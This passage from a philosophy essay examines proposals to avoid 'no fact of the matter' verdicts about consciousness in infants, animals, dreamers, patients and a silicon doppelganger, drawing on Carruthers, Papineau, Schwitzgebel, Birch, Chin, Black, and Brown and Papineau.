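Carruthers seems to gain more from the argument, since it supports his premise that consciousness is all-or-nothing. But Simon points out that the leading theories define consciousness in vague terms, so if "phenomenally conscious" is not vague, none of them can be more than approximately correct. That includes the theory that consciousness is globally broadcast nonconceptual content, because "globally broadcast" is vague about how widely a brain has to distribute something. Carruthers would then face the contradiction that Barcellos described, even without any assumption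 about how representation evolved. He could avoid it by rejecting Simon's first premise, but he would lose Simon's argument for the all-or-nothing premise and have to rely again on examples such as drowsiness.

Simon says that his question matters for fish, developing foetuses and people in vegetative or minimally conscious states. If his argument works, a minimally conscious patient can't be a borderline case of consciousness, however much of her workspace she has lost. But there might still be no fact about whether she is conscious, if she has only one of two properties and nothing settles which of them the word "conscious" refers to.

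## Ways of stopping the spread

A defender of the no-fact view who wants to keep facts about babies, patients or dreamers has to change the view. Philosophers have proposed several changes, mostly with animals in mind. Comparing the human cases with a monkey and with Papineau's doppelganger helps show what each change would do for humans.

### Seven minds and four candidates

The table below is only an illustration. It applies the rule that follows from Papineau's argument, on which a creature is definitely conscious if it has every candidate property, definitely not conscious if it has none, and otherwise undecided. Suppose that research on adults has left four candidates:

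- **Cortex:** activity of a kind that only a mammal's cortex produces.
- **Core workspace:** broadcasting content to memory and to the systems that choose actions.
- **Speech:** broadcasting content to systems that can put it into words.
- **Reflection:** being able, in one's present state, to think about one's own experiences.

Some of the entries are guesses. For example, nobody knows whether a mute right hemisphere can reflect. In the patient's case, we have to assume that doctors somehow know the patient's workspace is fragmented.

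| Case | Cortex | Core workspace | Speech | Reflection | Is it conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking adult | yes | yes | yes | yes | definitely |
| Ordinary dreamer | yes | yes | yes | no | no fact |
| Mute right hemisphere | yes | yes | no | yes | no fact |
| Infant | yes | yes | no | no | no fact |
| Monkey | yes | yes | no | no | no fact |
| Minimally conscious patient | yes | no | no | no | no fact |
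| Silicon doppelganger | no | yes | yes | yes | no fact |

If all four candidates are kept, only the waking adult is definitely conscious. Ruling out reflection as a candidate would add the dreamer, and ruling out speech instead would add the right hemisphere. Ruling out both would also add the infant and the monkey. These two have the same entries for all four candidates, so no selection of candidates separates them. To do that, a defender needs a property that infants and adults have but monkeys lack. Some fine detail of human nerve cells might qualify, but it would be hard to explain why a baby's pain should depend on it.

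Cases can become settled when a candidate is dropped and unsettled when one is added, but never the reverse. Critics may not like how a case is settled. If research ruled out cortical activity as a candidate, the doppelganger would definitely be conscious, and the patient, who has none of the other three properties, would definitely not be. If the ability to relive past events were added as a fifth candidate, there would be no fact about whether a healthy adult who lacks it is conscious.

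Carruthers's arguments don't fit the table exactly. His positive argument depends only on reflection, and he says there is no fact about whether a creature that cannot reflect is conscious. Papineau's rule would instead make such a creature definitely unconscious if reflection were the only candidate. Carruthers would also probably change the dreamer's last entry to "yes", since the dreamer keeps the ability to reflect even while he can't use it.

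### Holding that nothing is lost

Carruthers accepts that there is no fact about whether the infant and some patients are conscious, but he denies that this is a problem. In *The Positive Semantic Argument* he writes that "the fact that there is no fact of the matter doesn't matter", because he thinks there is no real property to ask about beyond the nonconceptual content that leads humans to imagine zombies. He also concludes that once psychologists stop asking about consciousness, they have no special reason to study animals' workspaces rather than, say, the networks that guide movement, whose outputs are unconscious in humans.

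If this reason is good, it also applies to adults. An adult's headache has no further property either, so the fact that she is conscious is only the fact that a certain concept applies to her. It is hard to see why that fact should matter for her if its absence doesn't matter for the baby. Carruthers can accept this because he thinks consciousness isn't what matters morally. But someone who believes an adult's pain matters because of how it feels can't rely on his reassurance about babies.

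Birch defends the opposing moral view with what he calls the higher priority principle. Under this principle, the interests of a being that consciously experiences what happens to them deserve more priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious.

Someone who sides with Carruthers might say that a different property matters morally. Many creatures represent things as good or bad for them, and Carruthers has proposed a theory of such representations that doesn't require them to be conscious. Birch replies that unconscious representations of value don't seem to be enough. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones even when the amounts were shown subliminally. A simple program that learns from rewards also represents value, and most people don't think its interests deserve special priority. Unlike such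 a program, a baby remembers, seeks comfort and stays upset, and these facts may be enough to explain why surgeons should give her an anaesthetic. But a defender of this view still has to explain why these facts matter if it is neither true nor false that she feels anything.

Birch considers four rules for someone who accepts his principle and has to deal with animals about whose consciousness there is no fact. Their costs are clearer when we apply them to newborns:

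1. We may treat the creature as conscious or as not conscious, provided we are consistent. A surgeon could then disregard newborns' pain as long as he always did so.
2. We must treat the creature as conscious whenever it might suffer. This protects newborns, but if we could save only one of two beings from torture, it would give no preference to the one that was definitely conscious.
3. We must treat the creature as conscious but give absolute priority to beings that are definitely conscious. An adult's mild headache would then come before a newborn's surgical pain.
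4. We must treat the creature as conscious but give somewhat more weight to beings that are definitely conscious. Birch points out that nothing tells us how much more.

Birch finds all four rules troubling. He imagines a species of bird that evolves a human capacity for ethical thought and uses the same reasoning to discount the interests of mammals, because their brains differ from its own. Carruthers doesn't have to choose among these rules, because he rejects the principle that makes them necessary. On his view there is still a line, but it separates mature humans from everyone else, including babies and some patients as well as monkeys.

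### Starting from clear human cases

People learn the word "pain" both from their own pains and from hearing others talk about crying babies. A defender might therefore say that clear human examples, including babies, fix the meaning of our words for experience.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defines consciousness by examples, all of them from adults. He asks readers to notice what they see, to pinch the back of one hand, and to think about whom they would bring back from the dead. He contrasts these experiences with knowledge a person isn't currently recalling and with the processes that keep someone balanced while walking. He thinks the experiences obviously share a property, and that "conscious" refers to that property even though we don't know which physical property it is, or whether it is physical at all.

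Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, doubt that examples are enough to settle what "conscious" refers to. If someone points at a shoe and says "that", she might mean this particular shoe, shoes of this type, shoes in general or leather. Her listener needs some idea of what kind of thing she means. They suggest that for "conscious" the extra information may have been that the states are internal and that people can introspect them. This works well for adults but badly for newborns, who probably can't introspect anything. A defender could say that only the original examples have to be introspectible, and that other states count if they are of the same sort. But something still has to settle what makes a state the same sort.

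If we insist that infants are among the examples, "conscious" can't refer to a property they lack. In the table, this rules out speech and reflection, so the monkey becomes definitely conscious along with the infant. Leaving monkeys off the list of examples doesn't change this, because a word can apply to things nobody used in teaching it. Children who learn "bird" from sparrows and pigeons can still apply it correctly to a penguin. We could add that only humans count, but then we would be deciding to exclude monkeys, and we would learn nothing from that decision about what a monkey's injury is like for it.

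Including more kinds of humans among the examples of consciousness can bring in other animals too. Adding ordinary dreamers shows only that reflection isn't required, which isn't enough to include monkeys. Adding minimally conscious patients leaves the cortical activity as the only thing the examples share, and we have assumed that other mammals have it too. This approach therefore separates humans from other animals only if every example is a person who can talk or reflect.

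### Letting scientists find the natural kind

People can refer to a kind of thing they understand badly. Schwitzgebel points out that in the year 1500 people's concepts of gold, planets and living things were poor and partly mistaken, yet those concepts still picked out real things. People may have thought there were borderline cases between lead and gold but none between living and non-living things, when the truth is closer to the reverse. If "this feeling" works the same way, it may refer to a natural kind that includes babies and many animals, whatever adults have in mind when they use the phrase.

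Chin finds this approach in the work of Block and of Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne. Scientists start with a sample of creatures that are clearly conscious, look for a natural kind they belong to, and then find out which other creatures belong to it. Shea's idea that a concept refers to whatever explains our successful inferences could guide the search. Birch illustrates this with the woman who talks about "that sort of neighbourhood". If she correctly expects that someone will soon clear up litter in such places, and prosperity explains this better than the absence of guns, then prosperity is the better candidate for what she means.

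The core workspace seems to explain, without any help from speech or reflection, why we can usually infer that people will remember what they consciously see. If that is the inference that counts, speech and reflection are removed from the table, and the infant and the monkey are both definitely conscious. But someone defending speech as a candidate could appeal to another inference, that a person who consciously sees something can tell us about it, which nearly always succeeds with adults. The best reply is that it succeeds because of two separate facts, that the content is in the workspace and that the person can talk. An aphasic man's toothache would then be as good an example of the kind as anyone else's.

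Birch adds that if most animals turned out to be borderline members of a supposed natural kind, scientists would have reason to look for a better one. By this standard, the full human set of consumer systems is a poor candidate for a natural kind, because infants, many patients and many animals match it only partly. Carruthers can reply that "this feeling" doesn't refer to a kind, but that reply depends on his disputable theory of meaning.

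The sample may also belong to several kinds at once. Chin calls this the multiple kinds problem and compares it with biologists' long disagreement about what counts as a species. He argues that, under certain conditions, biologists may stipulate which kind they mean by "species" based on their empirical interests, and that consciousness scientists may do the same. Different groups could then use "conscious" for different kinds. His examples of creatures that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious include late-stage foetuses and some patients in a vegetative state, as well as fish and octopuses.

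Chin describes Block's warning that a stipulation of this sort might not settle the matter, because after scientists have classified a creature as conscious, we could still ask whether its state feels the same as ours. Chalmers objects more bluntly that nobody can define a mouse's experience into or out of existence. Chin thinks he can answer both, but even if he can, his proposal gives the critics less than they wanted. A patient might be conscious in the sense that suits one research group but not in the sense that suits another, and her family would learn nothing from this that they couldn't have learned from a description of her brain. Carruthers already allows scientists to stipulate a boundary, but Chin's version is less arbitrary because scientists would be choosing among real kinds.

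Probably none of these kinds includes all humans and no other animals. A kind defined by cortical activity would include mammals but not birds or octopuses, and one defined by a core workspace might include all three. A kind defined by speech and reflection would exclude most animals, but also human infants.

### Allowing borderline cases

Schwitzgebel would drop the assumption that consciousness is all-or-nothing. He argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp boundary separates what is conscious from what isn't, or there are borderline cases.

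The first two possibilities, that everything is conscious and that nothing is, hardly avoid the choice between a sharp boundary and a blurred one. Someone who thinks that every electron is conscious still has to say whether every pair of electrons forms a further conscious being. Unless every scattered collection of particles does, there must be a boundary, and it is either sharp or blurred. Someone who thinks that nothing is conscious in the philosophers' demanding sense will still want a word for what distinguishes feeling a pinch from keeping one's balance, and can ask whether what that word describes has a sharp boundary.

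Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp boundary, starting from the fact that nearly all the leading scientific theories identify consciousness with something that comes in degrees. For example, information can be available to more or fewer systems, for a longer or shorter time. A sharp boundary might still exist if consciousness appeared suddenly, as ice does when water freezes. But many properties of water change together when it freezes. We don't always find such a change when people fall asleep or come round from an anaesthetic, and researchers have found no moment in a child's development when everything changes at once. If consciousness appears suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly change, it makes almost no difference to anything, which few people believe.

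The first appearance of consciousness might instead be tiny. Schwitzgebel compares it to having one penny, which is sharply different from having none but buys almost nothing. Some creature or state would then have the smallest possible amount of experience, such as a single grey dot. A lizard is a bad candidate because it has complex vision, and if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a dot. The same is true of ants and snails. We would have to look for this minimal experience in something as simple as a thermostat, or else believe that an animal with rich senses could have so little experience. Schwitzgebel concludes that anyone who rejects these options and thinks consciousness has a natural basis should accept borderline cases of consciousness.

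Schwitzgebel's argument is persuasive if one shares his starting point, but it doesn't tell us where the borderline cases are. He suggests that they may include some animals, foetuses, people falling asleep and adults' perception of things they barely see. If an experimenter shows a healthy adult a picture and then masks it, she will usually see it if it was shown for 200 milliseconds and miss it if it was shown for 30. If it was shown for some time in between, it might be neither true nor false that she saw it consciously. Few people will mind this result, even though it applies to healthy adults.

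Schwitzgebel assumes that newborns are definitely conscious, so any borderline period comes before birth. But he also allows that if consciousness requires sophisticated self-representation, some social mammals and birds may be borderline cases. Newborns show little sign of such self-representation, so the same theory would make them borderline cases too. Accepting borderline cases is therefore compatible with newborns being definitely conscious only if consciousness doesn't require such sophisticated abilities.

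Dropping Carruthers's premise that consciousness is all-or-nothing removes one of his reasons for doubting that there are facts about babies' consciousness. A baby who partly matches the adult workspace could then be partly conscious, or clearly conscious because the match is good enough. Borderline cases elsewhere don't make her case less clear. Schwitzgebel points out that cars and bicycles are plainly vehicles, even though it is unclear whether a motor home with its wheels off is one.

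Papineau's argument still works if consciousness has a blurred boundary. Schwitzgebel argues only for the blurred boundary, and doubts that it is unsettled which property "conscious" refers to. But he adds that both could be true, since each of Papineau's candidate properties probably has borderline cases. The yeses and noes in the table would then become degrees, and the doppelganger would still have plenty of some candidates and none of another.

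On Schwitzgebel's view, we have no reason to expect a line between humans and other animals. The blurred region may include some animals and some humans, such as foetuses. People with severe brain injuries may pass through it as they recover, which is when a doctor would most want a definite answer.

### Adding function to the concept

Black thinks Carruthers goes wrong earlier, in assuming that phenomenal concepts have no logical connection with functional ones. Black says there is a connection, but it runs only one way. We can't deduce that someone is in pain from a description of what her brain does, but we can learn something about what any experience must do by reflecting on our own.

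Black starts from three features of experience. When we try to attend to an experience of an apple, we end up attending to the apple, which suggests that experiences represent things. Experiences also fit together, since the redness and smell belong to one apple, which appears in a certain place relative to the perceiver's body. And many experiences feel good or bad and move us to act. He adds that nearly all theories of representation require a state's content to be available to a system that uses it to pursue goals. He concludes that conscious experience must provide a constantly updated, unified map of an organism in its environment, and that decision-making systems must be able to use the map.

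Black's view answers Carruthers's complaint that nothing makes one consumer system more important than another. If Black is right, decision-making matters more than speech because the concept of experience implies something about decisions but not about speech. Infants and many animals could meet the condition.

Black says he has given necessary conditions for consciousness, not sufficient ones. His proposal can therefore show that some creatures are not conscious. In the table, the minimally conscious patient would be one of them, since her contents don't reach the systems that choose actions. But the proposal can't by itself show that the infant is conscious, because there may be further necessary conditions. Reflection could be one, and it is hard to rule out by introspection, since anyone who introspects is reflecting.

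Black also expects his proposal to remove most of the difficulty that Papineau raised, but it seems to leave open whether the doppelganger is conscious. In humans, P and S both come with the function that introspection reveals, so we can't learn which of them consciousness is by studying the function. Black could add that scientists usually accept an identity because it gives the best explanation, and that the best explanation here identifies consciousness with whatever plays the role he describes. His proposal would then be a guide to finding the right natural kind, and it would include the monkey along with the infant.

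Some human cases also test the details of Black's account. Black holds that pain couldn't be the experience it is without motivating us in the way it does. He considers Hilary Putnam's imaginary super-Spartans, who have trained themselves never to show pain, and replies that they still feel the urge to show it. The morphine patients whose pain no longer bothers them are a harder case, because they seem to lack even that urge. The man who dreams that a dog is biting him has a map too, but it isn't a map of the bedroom he is lying in. Black would have to say that an inaccurate map is enough and that decisions made in a dream count. He allows readers to reject some of the details, and his general point needs only one functional requirement that we can learn about from experience itself.

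Black thinks scientists can use the same kinds of evidence, from brains and behaviour, for humans and other animals, and he does not try to preserve a line between them.

### No fact about anyone

All these proposals assume that there is a fact about whether the waking adult is conscious. Brown and Papineau give a reason to doubt even this, based on a dispute among materialists. Illusionists say that nobody is conscious, because consciousness would have to be something that no physical thing could be. Other materialists say that people are conscious and consciousness is physical. The two groups agree about everything that exists, and Brown and Papineau argue that they disagree only about how to make an imprecise word precise.

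Brown and Papineau compare the word "conscious" with other words that scientists have had to reconsider. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, and when they discovered that there was no such fluid, they said that caloric didn't exist. Astronomers once thought that stars were fixed in rotating spheres, but they kept talking about stars after discovering that there were no spheres. Brown and Papineau think the meanings of the words forced neither choice. While everyone believed that caloric was a fluid, nobody needed to decide whether being a fluid was part of what the word meant. Chemists today don't need to decide whether an atom must have a nucleus by definition, since all atoms have one. Similarly, until recently most people took it for granted that experiences weren't physical, so they never settled whether being nonphysical was part of what "conscious" meant.

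To represent this in the table, we would add a column for some non-physical feature. If materialism is true, every entry in that column is "no", and the waking adult becomes another undecided case. The instability objection then no longer applies. But the result is very hard to accept. When a woman burns her hand and thinks "I am in pain", her thought may be neither true nor false until people decide how to use the word.

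Brown and Papineau think that nothing substantial depends on the decision, and they say the same about free will. We can ask whether to punish people whose choices obey physical laws without first deciding whether to call those choices free. Similarly, a doctor could ask how to treat a newborn whose cortex responds to a needle without using the word "conscious". This is close to Carruthers's claim that nothing is lost, but it also covers the doctor's case.

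Someone might object that caloric was only part of a theory, whereas we feel a burn before we have any theory about it. Brown and Papineau could reply that people also saw the stars before they had theories about them. They did, but they kept the word "star", so the comparison favours keeping "conscious". Brown and Papineau also lean this way, since they find it "rather more sensible" to accept that conscious states are physical than to say there aren't any. If we follow them, the extra column disappears and the waking adult is definitely conscious again, though partly because of a choice about words.

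Their argument doesn't put animals in a worse position than humans. They suggest that the way cats control their actions and respond to their surroundings may be enough for consciousness, as long as cats also meet any requirement that illusionists add. If that requirement is something non-physical, cats and humans both fail it. So if they are right about what else the word requires, a cat is conscious if a human is, whether or not consciousness has to be non-physical. They add that, for other reasons, the word may not settle whether shrimps, or even cats, are conscious. Whether a line separates humans from cats therefore depends on other possible requirements, such as reflection and speech. Letting consciousness be physical doesn't change whether infants and monkeys meet those requirements.
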